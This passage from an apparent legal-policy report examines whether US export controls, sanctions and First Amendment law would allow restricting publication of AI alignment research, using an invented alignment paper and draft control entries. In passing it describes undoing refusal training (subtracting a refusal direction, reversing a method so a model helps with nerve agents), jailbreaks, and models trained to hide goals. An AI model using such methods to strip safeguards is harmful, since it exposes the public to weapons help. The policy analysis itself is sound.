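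Officials may be able to influence publication without sending a letter. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government certain advanced models up to 30 days before release, and HSF Kramer notes that it expressly creates no licensing requirement. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route. The order does not cover papers, but when Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give officials its reports on threats from hackers and other misusers before publishing them. That promise gives the government advance notice but no veto. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with BIS might offer the same for a sensitive alignment paper, or delay the paper after a phone call from officials.

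Letters also let officials avoid stating what they consider dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability at all. The narrower approach would require officials to show that an alignment paper improved on methods Chinese laboratories already had. The broader approach could cover almost any effective method for steering a model. Hoefer thinks the broader approach attracts agencies because it is easier to administer. Alignment research would be especially exposed to it because so much of the field is about controlling how models behave.

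### Listing alignment methods as military technology

The State Department could add alignment methods to the Munitions List. Of the existing powers, this would interfere most directly with publication, because the ITAR require approval before someone releases controlled technical data to the public. The company researcher would need that approval, but the student might not, because the ITAR exempt fundamental research at American universities. If the department listed the training code as a defense article, as it once did with encryption software, the exemptions for technical data would not protect the code.

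The listing would be hard to justify, because companies use the same alignment methods to keep customer-service chatbots polite, and a method for steering models in general has no obvious military character. Courts cannot review the listing itself, but the department gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper while still defending its control over his code. The encryption precedent therefore supports listing the training code more than listing the paper.

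### Sanctions and the Berman Amendment

Sanctions law reaches further than the EAR in some respects. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can block many kinds of dealings with foreigners, including services. According to the Harvard essay, American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud computing. A president might try to forbid Americans from supplying alignment methods to a state that censors.

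The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress strengthened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". It lists examples, including publications and films, and applies to any format or means of transmission. A finished research paper on a public website is close to the centre of what the amendment protects. It is less certain to cover source code and weights, though the phrase "regardless of format" supports covering them.

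The exemption excludes some exports that the government already controls for national security or to stop the spread of weapons, as well as acts that the espionage laws forbid. A valid export control on alignment methods might therefore weaken it. The Treasury Department has also read the exemption as covering only material that already exists, not services that help create it.

In 2003 the Treasury applied this reading to the IEEE, the engineering institute which Meyer had warned about encryption papers in 1977, and told it that editing manuscripts by Iranian authors required a licence. After protests from scientists and publishers, the department said in April 2004 that the institute's peer review and editing did not need one, and that December it issued a general permission for most publishing activities. The dispute suggests that sanctions threaten collaboration on a paper more than the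 finished text. If the student in the invented project worked with a co-author in a sanctioned country, their joint work could raise a problem even though anyone there could read the result.

### Secrecy orders, classification and funding

An invention secrecy order, like the one that briefly barred George Davida from disclosing his invention, requires a patent application. Companies often apply for patents before they publish, so the company in the hypothetical project is more exposed to such an order than a university team that plans only to post its work.

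Ordinary classification does not reach the paper either, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the paper is the work of a private company and an independent student. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which covers information about nuclear weapons whoever produces it. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The act does not cover AI, so officials could not use it against an alignment paper.

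Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose a similar system for AI research. Agencies would classify dangerous findings, including those made outside government, and publishing one would have consequences like those for leaking other classified information. They compare advances in algorithms to the nuclear science behind the bomb. They also recount a case in which secrecy seems to have mattered. In 1940, before any law required it, physicists outside Germany withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the measurement themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

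The graphite case shows that withholding one result can hold back a rival's whole programme. But it involved a small group of scientists and a single number that their rivals had measured incorrectly. An alignment method is usually easier to test, since a laboratory that tries a poor one can see that its model still misbehaves. Mark and Scher are also mainly worried about misaligned AI, which is a reason to classify research that makes models more powerful, but much less of a reason to classify a method that keeps them under control.

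The government can use grant and contract conditions to control papers only if someone agrees to those conditions. A condition like the 60-day wait in Leonard Adleman's grant could delay the student's part of the hypothetical project if the university accepted it, but it would not bind the company if the company paid for its own work.

### What Congress could add

Mark and Scher think either a classification system for AI research or a licensing system for AI models would need a new statute. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The argument seems strong against a general system for approving AI research. It is weaker against a small change to the EAR, because ECRA expressly gives Commerce power over technology and Commerce has narrowed the published exclusion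 before.

The bills introduced since 2025 deal mostly with systems, trade and collaboration. None of the three below has become law.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's power to the remote use of items subject to the EAR. It would have given the June order a firmer basis if the models were controlled items. It would not reach a published paper, because published papers are not subject to the EAR.

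**Trade in AI with China.** Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025. It would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, and would stop Americans from doing AI research there or with certain Chinese organisations. The bill comes closest to restricting alignment papers, because Chinese readers can download a method that an author posts publicly, even if the author does not single out China. The EAR's exclusions would protect the author if courts applied them to the ban, but if courts treated the ban as independent of the EAR, prosecutors could argue that the posting was an illegal export. Joint research with a Chinese university would be at greater risk than publication.

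**Superintelligence.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. These provisions would restrict building systems rather than writing about them, but a pause could still prevent a paper whose method must be tested by training or modifying an advanced model.

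Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

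## Would a publication restriction survive in court?

Suppose Commerce uses its existing powers to restrict the hypothetical alignment project. It adds to the control list any method that lets a trainer control how an AI model treats a chosen subject, and it denies these methods the exclusions for published work and fundamental research. The two authors must get a licence before they post the paper, the training code or the weights. The rule copies the 1996 encryption controls, including their vague grounds for refusal, loose deadline and lack of court review, except that it also covers papers.

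If the authors sued, a judge would have to answer some or all of these questions:

1. Is the restricted material speech? If it isn't, the First Amendment claim fails.
2. Does the rule require permission beforehand, or punish people afterwards? Judges presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional.
3. Does the rule depend on what the speech is about? If so, the government normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.
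4. Does the licensing system have clear standards, a short deadline and prompt court review, with the burden of proof on the government?
5. Is the danger grave and certain enough for the national security exception?

### The paper and the training code

The paper is plainly speech. In July 1981 Theodore Olson, who ran the Justice Department office that advises the government on constitutional questions, wrote an opinion for the Commerce Department on export controls for technical information. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1981), he said that no court had ever given such scientific material less than full First Amendment protection.

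The government might reply that a company's research is commercial speech, which gets weaker protection. Mark and Scher think a court could take that view. Olson's first opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), suggests this would be a mistake. He found that the Supreme Court had mostly limited the term to speech that promotes a sale, and he thought an author's wish for profit was not enough, since writers of all kinds charge for their work. The research paper would therefore not be commercial speech, though a brochure for the company's alignment service might be.

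The status of the training code depends more on where the authors sue. In the Sixth Circuit they could rely on *Junger*, which treats source code in general as speech. In New Jersey, Pennsylvania or Delaware they would face a newer ruling by the Third Circuit, the appeals court for those states. The case involved Defense Distributed, a Texas company whose computer files let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers, and the company sued.

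On 12 February 2026, the company lost *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment covers code only if the particular use that a law burdens communicates ideas. To decide this, judges must look at the form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to musical scores because music is always expressive, whereas some code only performs a task. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob one.

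Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech, because the company's complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files did or conveyed, and the company had turned down a chance to amend it. She therefore never reached the prior restraint claim. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article on a gun-rights site, overstates the ruling by reporting that the court held "pure code" to be unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided judges find the code expressive.

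The hypothetical project's training code should pass Krause's test, because its developers wrote it in a language that other researchers read and are posting it so that those researchers can check the method. They would need to explain both facts in detail in their complaint, ideally with statements from people who read such code to check methods, as Bernstein did.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered "without more". In an earlier request for extra time, Defense Distributed (2026) objected to having to plead, file by file, that code is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case. If it does, its answer could replace both the Third Circuit's test and the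 Sixth Circuit's.

### Whether weights are speech

Weights are much harder to defend as speech than source code is. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine. A typical model has billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by reading them.

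He allows for some exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even if the game's object code is not speech. Someone might also post weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under the test from the draft-card case.

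Mark and Scher likewise think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They compare weights with object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But the panel left that question open, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit treated even object code as speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another, so the comparison settles little about whether weights are protected. According to Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the group that supervised the work presents it as a starting point for further research.

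Several civil liberties groups are more hopeful about First Amendment protection. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and the technology organisation Mozilla led a submission to the government which relied on the source code cases to warn that courts may find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, says his case established code as speech. Rozenshtein thinks this goes well beyond the ruling, which in his view showed only that something can be code and still be speech.

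If weights are speech, there is a strong argument for strict scrutiny, because the hypothetical rule would cover weights based on what the model has learned to say or refuse to say. The best argument that weights are speech probably rests on how other researchers use them. A sceptical reader can run the modified model, try to trick it into discussing nerve agents, and examine its internal activity to see what the method changed. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit counted similar testing of source code as part of scientific exchange.

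Rozenshtein, again drawing on Kerr, answers that a padlock isn't speech even though taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works. This is persuasive for a model that millions of people download and run, but less so for a small model released with a paper that hardly anyone uses except to check the paper's results. Krause's test would let a judge treat the two models differently.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections. This seems sensible for the government too. If Commerce uses one procedure for both papers and weights, and that procedure is unlawful for papers, it could lose its control over weights as well, just as the 1999 order in *Bernstein* covered more than source code.

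### Permission beforehand or punishment afterwards

Requiring a licence to publish the paper is a prior restraint. The Justice Department's own lawyers doubted such rules long before Bernstein sued. Their 1978 opinion on cryptography faulted the ITAR for lacking meaningful safeguards, according to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. The lawyers thought the government might be able to keep its licensing system if it defined more precisely when officials could refuse a licence and promptly took each refusal to court to justify it.

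Olson stood by that opinion in 1981, under a new president from the other party. Commerce had drafted a rule that required a licence to export technical data and exempted basic but not applied research. Olson advised that the results of applied research were entitled to full protection. He thought courts would not make a professor get a licence before telling foreign students something merely because it might help someone overhaul certain computer chips. He also thought the government could not bar a scientist in advance from telling colleagues, some of them foreign, about an experiment that might help produce another high-technology item. He considered the distinction between basic and applied research too slight to justify a licence requirement, and warned that courts might well strike down the whole rule.

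The alignment paper is applied research of this kind, and the possibility that Chinese engineers may read it does not strengthen the government's case. Olson noted that Americans have a right to communicate with foreigners, even citizens of hostile countries. His opinions are 45 years old and do not bind judges. But government lawyers rarely have reason to exaggerate the legal weaknesses of their own side's rules, so their doubts deserve more weight than a plaintiff's would.

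Olson suggested instead a law that punished people afterwards, which he thought could cover "a far broader range of conduct". Congress might make it a crime to export technical data knowing or intending that this would probably harm national security. Anyone unsure could ask Commerce for advice, but would not have to. Prosecutors who charged the alignment authors would then have to prove what those authors knew about this paper's likely effects. A general awareness that censors read research should not be enough.

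Even such a law might fail. Olson supported it by analogy with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which allows the government to punish speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A paper on training methods does not urge anyone to do anything, and any censorship that follows is probably legal in the country where it happens. A criminal law would be easier to justify than a licensing requirement, but a careful author would still have a good defence.

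Authors with a strong case against a licence requirement could also have to wait years to publish. Before its dispute with New Jersey, Defense Distributed sued the State Department, which had used the ITAR to stop it from posting gun files online without approval. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the requirement while the lawsuit continued. Two of the three judges thought the risk to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech, but did not decide whether the company's First Amendment claim was sound. Judge Edith Jones dissented and, as Rozenshtein notes, cited *Corley*. The government settled two years later, so the Fifth Circuit never ruled on the constitutional question.

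### Content and safeguards

The hypothetical rule applies to papers on one subject, so a judge would probably call it content-based. The government could answer that it cares only about what a method does, not about any opinion in the paper. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Corley*, but that case involved a program that decrypted DVDs, whereas a paper has no effect until someone reads it and decides to act.

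The government might then compare the paper to an aeronautical chart. In a 1991 case that Krause cites, the Ninth Circuit likened such charts to a compass, a technical tool that pilots rely on without question. It contrasted them with a book about mushrooms, which it called "pure thought and expression". A file of exact settings for a particular model may resemble a chart, but a paper that explains why a method works, reports where it fails and invites criticism is much closer to the book.

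Under strict scrutiny, a court might accept that national security is a compelling interest, but the government would struggle to show that the rule is narrowly tailored. The rule would stop the authors from explaining how to keep a chatbot from helping with nerve agents, which the government presumably wants developers to know. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court doesn't require the tailoring to be perfect. But that method is the only one in the paper, so the restriction on useful work would be more than a minor side effect.

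The rule's procedure would fail for the same reasons the encryption rules failed in 1999. Commerce could write narrower criteria and set a firm deadline by itself. Court review would be harder to provide, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. To provide it, Commerce could promise to take every refusal to a judge, or Congress could change the act.

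Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for AI models could survive with such safeguards, and they may be right, but the safeguards would help much less with a restriction on papers. The film censors in *Freedman* were partly looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, and the safeguards ensured that a judge would quickly separate obscene films from protected ones. A scientific paper is already protected speech, so a fast and fair hearing would only make the government justify suppressing it sooner, and for that the government needs the national security exception.

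### The national security exception

In *Near v. Minnesota*, Chief Justice Hughes gave an example of the exception, writing that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Forty years later, the *New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification alone did not stop the newspaper from printing them, so the government had to ask the courts for an order blocking publication. The Supreme Court refused in June 1971, by six votes to three.

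The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. All nine justices also wrote separately, and the best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion Justice Byron White joined. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute these words to the Court, which overstates their authority because only two justices signed the opinion. White added that prosecutors might still be able to charge the newspapers after publication.

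The government has won such a case at least once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March 1979. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no specific statute covered them. He also considered wrongly restricting a magazine's freedom a lesser mistake than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to a nuclear war.

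The order lasted about six months. That September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether Warren had been right, so other courts may consider his ruling but don't have to follow it.

Warren's reasoning could still help the government, because he found it enough that the article might speed up the development of a bomb. A government lawyer could argue that the alignment paper would similarly speed up a censor's work. But Warren accepted an uncertain contribution because the weapon could kill millions of people, and he had a statute that expressly covered the information. In the alignment case, the government would have neither a comparable danger nor such a statute to cite.

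### What evidence could bring an alignment method within it?

The government could also allege a danger other than censorship. Suppose the invented method also works in reverse, so that a few changes to the training code make a model willing to help with nerve agents after its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose too that it works on a capable model people have already downloaded. A court applying Stewart's standard would treat the two dangers very differently.

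| The damage must be | A stronger censor abroad | Help with nerve agents from a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The censor must adopt the method, and it must work better than what the censor has | Government testers can try the method before the hearing |
| Direct | Regulators, companies and engineers must each act on it | A reader can act alone, but still needs chemicals, equipment and skill |
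| Immediate | Probably months or years | Perhaps days for the instructions, longer for an attack |
| Irreparable | A later government can lift censorship, but not undo all its effects | Nobody can recall the downloaded model or reverse the deaths |
| To the United States or its people | Mostly to people in the censoring state | Americans could be among the victims |

The last row is a serious problem for a rule justified by the risk of foreign censorship. Stewart wrote about damage to the American nation and people, and foreign censorship, however cruel, directly harms people elsewhere. The government could argue that better censorship makes a regime more stable, that stability makes it more aggressive, and that its aggression threatens Americans. Each step makes the damage less direct and less certain. Even an intercepted memo showing that a foreign ministry planned to use the method next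 month would establish only the first step.

A nerve-agent case could be much stronger, but the government would need test results, not just expert worry. It would have to show that people without advanced training got further toward making a nerve agent with the altered model than with textbooks, search engines and other available models. It would also have to show that the paper made the difference, because blocking it would prevent very little if people could already remove the model's safeguards in some other way. Even with good evidence, a judge might block only the settings and code that reverse the training and allow the rest to be published.

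Mark and Scher, who favour classifying some AI research, also expect a restraint on such research to survive in court only with hard evidence. They find no clear precedent for allowing a restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. They note that with nuclear weapons, the government could point to the harm the bomb had already done.

### Helping a censor directly

The government has much more power when an American works with a particular foreign organisation. Olson's first opinion relied on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which an aerospace company agreed to give a French firm technical help. The State Department refused a licence, the company helped anyway, and a trial court convicted it. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial, but accepted that the government may require a licence for such help if the information relates directly to an item on the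 Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the company could be convicted only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the French firm intended to use it for military purposes.

Olson compared this with conspiracy. A person who agrees to help rob a bank and supplies the floor plan cannot claim the plan was protected speech. A university lecturer whose audience may include a foreign engineer has made no such agreement, and Olson thought the government generally could not require a licence for the lecture. He described this as the difference between "conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing".

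The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The US government had designated both groups as terrorist organisations, and federal law makes it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The Court upheld the law as it applied to the plaintiffs, even though the law restricted speech based on its content. It reasoned that help with peaceful activities could free a group's resources for violence, and it did not require proof that either group was about to attack.

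Mark and Scher conclude that releasing a dangerous open model raises the same concern, but their comparison leaves out an important limit on the ruling. The law covered advice only if it was given to a designated group, in coordination with it, or under its direction, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently, even in the group's favour. Someone who posts a model or a paper for everyone has not coordinated with anybody. The law also imposed a criminal penalty rather than requiring speakers to apply for a licence.

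Together these cases suggest that a narrower rule might survive, such as one in which Congress forbids Americans to adapt an alignment method for a listed foreign censorship agency or to train its engineers. The government would still have to defend the choice of target, because the justices in *Holder* deferred to official judgments about terrorism, and a censorship ministry is not a terrorist group. But the rule would cover only work for the agency, so both authors could post their paper without asking permission.

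The hardest cases would involve foreign companies with ordinary commercial purposes. Suppose a chatbot company in Shanghai hires the American company to stop its model from discussing nerve agents, and its engineers learn the method well enough to use it on political subjects later. In *Edler* the court asked what the foreign firm intended, and the Shanghai company's intention is harmless. Olson suggested in a footnote that harmful intent might not be necessary, because help creates a capacity abroad that American law cannot control afterwards. That argument would allow the government to require a license for the contract, but it would not cover an engineer in Shanghai who learned the same method from the published paper and never contacted its authors.

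## Can a rule separate dangerous alignment techniques from useful ones?

Even if a court allowed a restriction on papers, officials would have to define which papers it covered. The rule imagined above covers any method for controlling how a model treats a chosen subject, which includes much of what companies do to make chatbots usable.

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed a legal ban on publishing alignment methods on the grounds that censors might use them. But people disagree about whether methods that help censors can be distinguished from those that prevent disasters.

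### Three positions on what to publish

One position is that researchers should hold back general steerability methods and publish only work aimed at catastrophic risks, such as ways to detect sabotage by a model. Everyone benefits if a foreign laboratory prevents its models from causing a disaster, but a better way to steer a model on any subject would also help censors. No researcher or organisation appears to have defended this in print as a publication policy. The nearest published argument is that alignment research should stop altogether, partly because jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training) help people under censorship, as VPNs do, and better alignment would prevent them. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a conference paper whose subtitle warns of a "Censor's Toolkit", describes this argument but rejects it.

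Others think the two kinds of work are the same. *AI alignment is censorship*, an essay in the online technology magazine Reboot, argues that the mechanisms are largely the same whatever people call them, because they all make some outputs more likely and others less likely. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a study of how models come to refuse requests, makes the milder claim that safety training resembles censorship in that it limits a model to the outputs somebody prefers.

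Dangerous alignment techniques are hard to separate from useful ones because the same method can serve both purposes. Write a steering method as a function *f*(*m*, *s*), which takes a model *m* and a subject *s* and returns a model that treats the subject differently. The invented alignment paper demonstrates *f* with *s* = nerve agents, and a censor would only have to change *s*. Officials can restrict things tied to one subject, such as a set of test questions or a finished model, but the paper's main contribution is *f*. The argument is weaker for safety methods that don't take a subject, such as cutting a model off from the internet, which is of little use to a censor.

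Ball and Hackemann also regard alignment methods as tools without a built-in purpose, but they want the research to continue because models without safeguards can help criminals and terrorists. They don't discuss limits on publication. Their remedies are independent audits, standard tests for censorship, competition among developers and more candid discussion of misuse in research papers. Most of these remedies require more openness about alignment, so their position is the closest of the three to publishing everything.

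### Three drafts of a control entry

Suppose officials nevertheless try to restrict the methods that help censors while sparing work on catastrophic risk. Here are three invented entries for the control list, each of which would apply to published papers as well as private transfers:

- **By purpose:** technology or software specially designed to make an AI model withhold or distort political, religious or historical information.
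- **By technical feature:** technology or software for changing a trained model's weights or internal activations so that it responds differently to a subject the user selects.
- **By performance:** technology or software that makes a language model refuse at least 99% of test requests on a selected subject, including reworded and translated requests, while lowering its accuracy on other subjects by no more than one percentage point.

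Four kinds of published method are a fair test of whether a rule can separate dangerous techniques from useful ones. The first is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The second is steering a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers associated with refusing, then add it to get more refusals or subtract it to get fewer. The third is testing whether a model has goals that its answers don't reveal. The fourth is supervising models more capable than their supervisors, for example by having two copies of a model argue opposite sides while a weaker judge decides which to reward.

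| Method | Entry by purpose | Entry by technical feature | Entry by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Misses it, though a censor can choose who does the rating | Catches it, along with the training of most chatbots | Usually misses it, because rewording still defeats many models |
| Steering internal activations | Misses it unless the demonstration is political | Catches it, including its use to undo censorship | Catches only the most reliable versions, whatever their subject |
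| Tests for hidden goals | Misses them | Misses the tests, but wrongly catches training a model to hide a goal so that researchers can check a test | Misses them |
| Supervising more capable models | Misses it | Wrongly catches it when the judge's decisions train the model on a chosen subject | Misses it unless the resulting model happens to pass |

The entry that defines techniques by purpose would be nearly useless, because hardly anyone publishes a method and says it is for censorship, and the people who write about censoring models are mostly trying to expose it. A censor could also use a method that somebody designed to make models polite. Ball and Hackemann point out that whoever runs preference training can select and brief the raters. They also report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of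 them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The entry defined by technical feature would cover the most methods a censor could use, but it would also do the most harm to useful research. Exempting work on nerve agents would not fix this, because an author could demonstrate any method on nerve agents and readers could then apply it to another subject.

The performance entry looks more precise than it is. The AI Diffusion Rule could set a numerical threshold because companies can count the operations in a training run, whereas a refusal rate depends on the model and on who wrote the test. A method with a true refusal rate of 98.8% would still reach 99% in about one in three tests of 1,000 requests. Worse, the entry would restrict safety methods only once they worked well. A censor could use a method that falls short of 99% and add other controls. *Financial Times* journalists,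 cited by Ball and Hackemann, watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had caught it.

A censor could also use the tests for hidden goals, to check whether a model that repeats official positions during testing would abandon them elsewhere. None of the three drafts covers that use. An entry broad enough to cover it would restrict one of the main ways of finding out whether a model is dangerous.

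### The control on "intrusion software"

Governments have already tried to write a rule for a technology that can protect or harm people, depending on who uses it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common export control lists and apply them through their own laws. After the Arab Spring, activists found that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the group, which then had 41 members, to add "intrusion software" to its list (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

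The members defined intrusion software by its technical features. It had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it also had to either take or alter data or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled products specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for "communication with" it, but not the software itself. They also controlled the technology required to develop intrusion software.

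The Commerce Department's draft of May 2015 made this wording stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about.

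Security researchers objected that the words "communication with" covered their defences. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the example of a malware sandbox, a sealed environment where defenders run captured malicious software to see what it does. The sandbox has to communicate with the malware. Courses and competitions where people practise attacking deliberately weak software also involve communicating with intrusion software. Cisco had released a tool that broke into a piece of ransomware to recover its victims' files, and Bratus thought the tool itself met the definition of intrusion software.

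The control on technology caused a different problem. BIS said that researchers could still send each other samples of malicious code. Bratus replied that samples were not enough, because defenders also need to know why an attack works and how to find others like it. He compared this to the quadratic formula, which lets anyone who understands it solve quadratic equations. An explanation good enough to help defenders stop a whole class of attacks will usually also help someone write one.

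The proposal left published work uncontrolled, but researchers share much of their security work privately before publishing it. Bratus and his students, many of them foreign, worked under confidentiality agreements with manufacturers, so their discussions could have become deemed exports. Google (2015) wanted to share information with its own engineers in any country, and asked for a simple flowchart showing when it needed a licence. In Britain, the ethics board at the University of Northumbria censored a student's dissertation because it might fall under the 2013 wording. EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) argued that the wording did not require this, so the case is better evidence about the effects of vague rules than of strict ones.

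BIS received almost 300 comments and abandoned the draft. American negotiators failed to get narrower wording from the other members in 2016, then succeeded in December 2017. BIS put the new text into American law in 2021.

| Wording that caused trouble | What it also covered | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it | Malware sandboxes, training exercises | "Command and control" replaced these words in 2017 |
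| Technology for developing intrusion software | Explanations of attacks that defenders share | Exemptions in 2017 for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Products for generating or delivering intrusion software | Some ordinary software updates | Exemption in 2017 for products limited to basic updates |
| A licence for every country except Canada (2015 US draft) | Routine work with foreign colleagues and customers | A broad licence exception in 2021 |

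The change to "command and control" narrowed the technical description, but the most important revisions depend on who the recipient is. The vulnerability exemption covers technology shared with those responsible for fixing a flaw so that they can fix it. The exception described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) allows exports to most destinations, but not to many foreign governments or to anyone the exporter has reason to know will break into a system without its owner's consent. Commerce said it wanted to keep American companies from "fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), a note from the law firm Wiley.

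The repairs are incomplete. Hinck noted that the members kept their broad definition of intrusion software, which left the status of legitimate tools outside the two exemptions unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that general research exchanges do not count as vulnerability disclosure if the recipient is not responsible for a fix, although they may qualify as fundamental research. The guidance covers 34 questions, compared with 32 in the guidance for the 2015 draft.

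### Would an exemption for safety research work?

An alignment rule could copy the vulnerability exemption and exempt any technology shared to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be harder to apply. A software flaw usually has an owner who can repair it, so officials can check whether the person receiving the details is that owner or works with them. Alignment has no equivalent owner to check against. For example, a Shanghai company that wants its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents is an appropriate recipient for a safety method, but it might also use the method for censorship.

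A public paper has no chosen recipient, so an exemption would have to depend on either the author's purpose or what readers might do. Almost every alignment author could honestly claim an exemption based on purpose, and the rule would restrict hardly anything. If the exemption depended on what readers might do, no general method would qualify. The intrusion software rule avoids this problem because it doesn't cover published material. An alignment rule that covered published papers would face it, so the 2017 exemptions are a poor precedent for such a rule.

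Exemptions make more sense for private exchanges. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) proposes one for companies that test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests can produce controlled information about pathogens, and many of the best testers are foreign, so showing them a prompt or a result may be a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run these tests and similar ones for chemical and nuclear risks.

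Bloomfield and colleagues would let approved organisations share this material with specialists from low-risk countries. Possible conditions include staff screening, record-keeping and periodic audits. These seem workable for a large company and its contractors, but would suit an independent researcher or a small university group poorly. The arrangement also would not help a Chinese specialist if officials left China off the list of low-risk countries.

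Their article also complicates the first position on publication. Material specific to weapons, such as detailed test questions about making nerve agents, is the easiest to separate from political censorship, but it is also the most likely to need secrecy for other reasons. In the invented project, officials might have better grounds today for restricting some unpublished test questions than for restricting the training method.

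The security debate suggests a draft that could work better than the three above. EFF thought a rule limited to particular end uses or end users would have a much better chance in court than the 2015 proposal. A similar rule for alignment would cover only unpublished methods, and only when the exporter knows that the recipient will use them to suppress lawful speech on a government's behalf. It would cover a contract to build a censor's chatbot but not research papers. Officials would still have trouble applying it to customers who don't disclose their plans.

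### Safety topics that rivals could share

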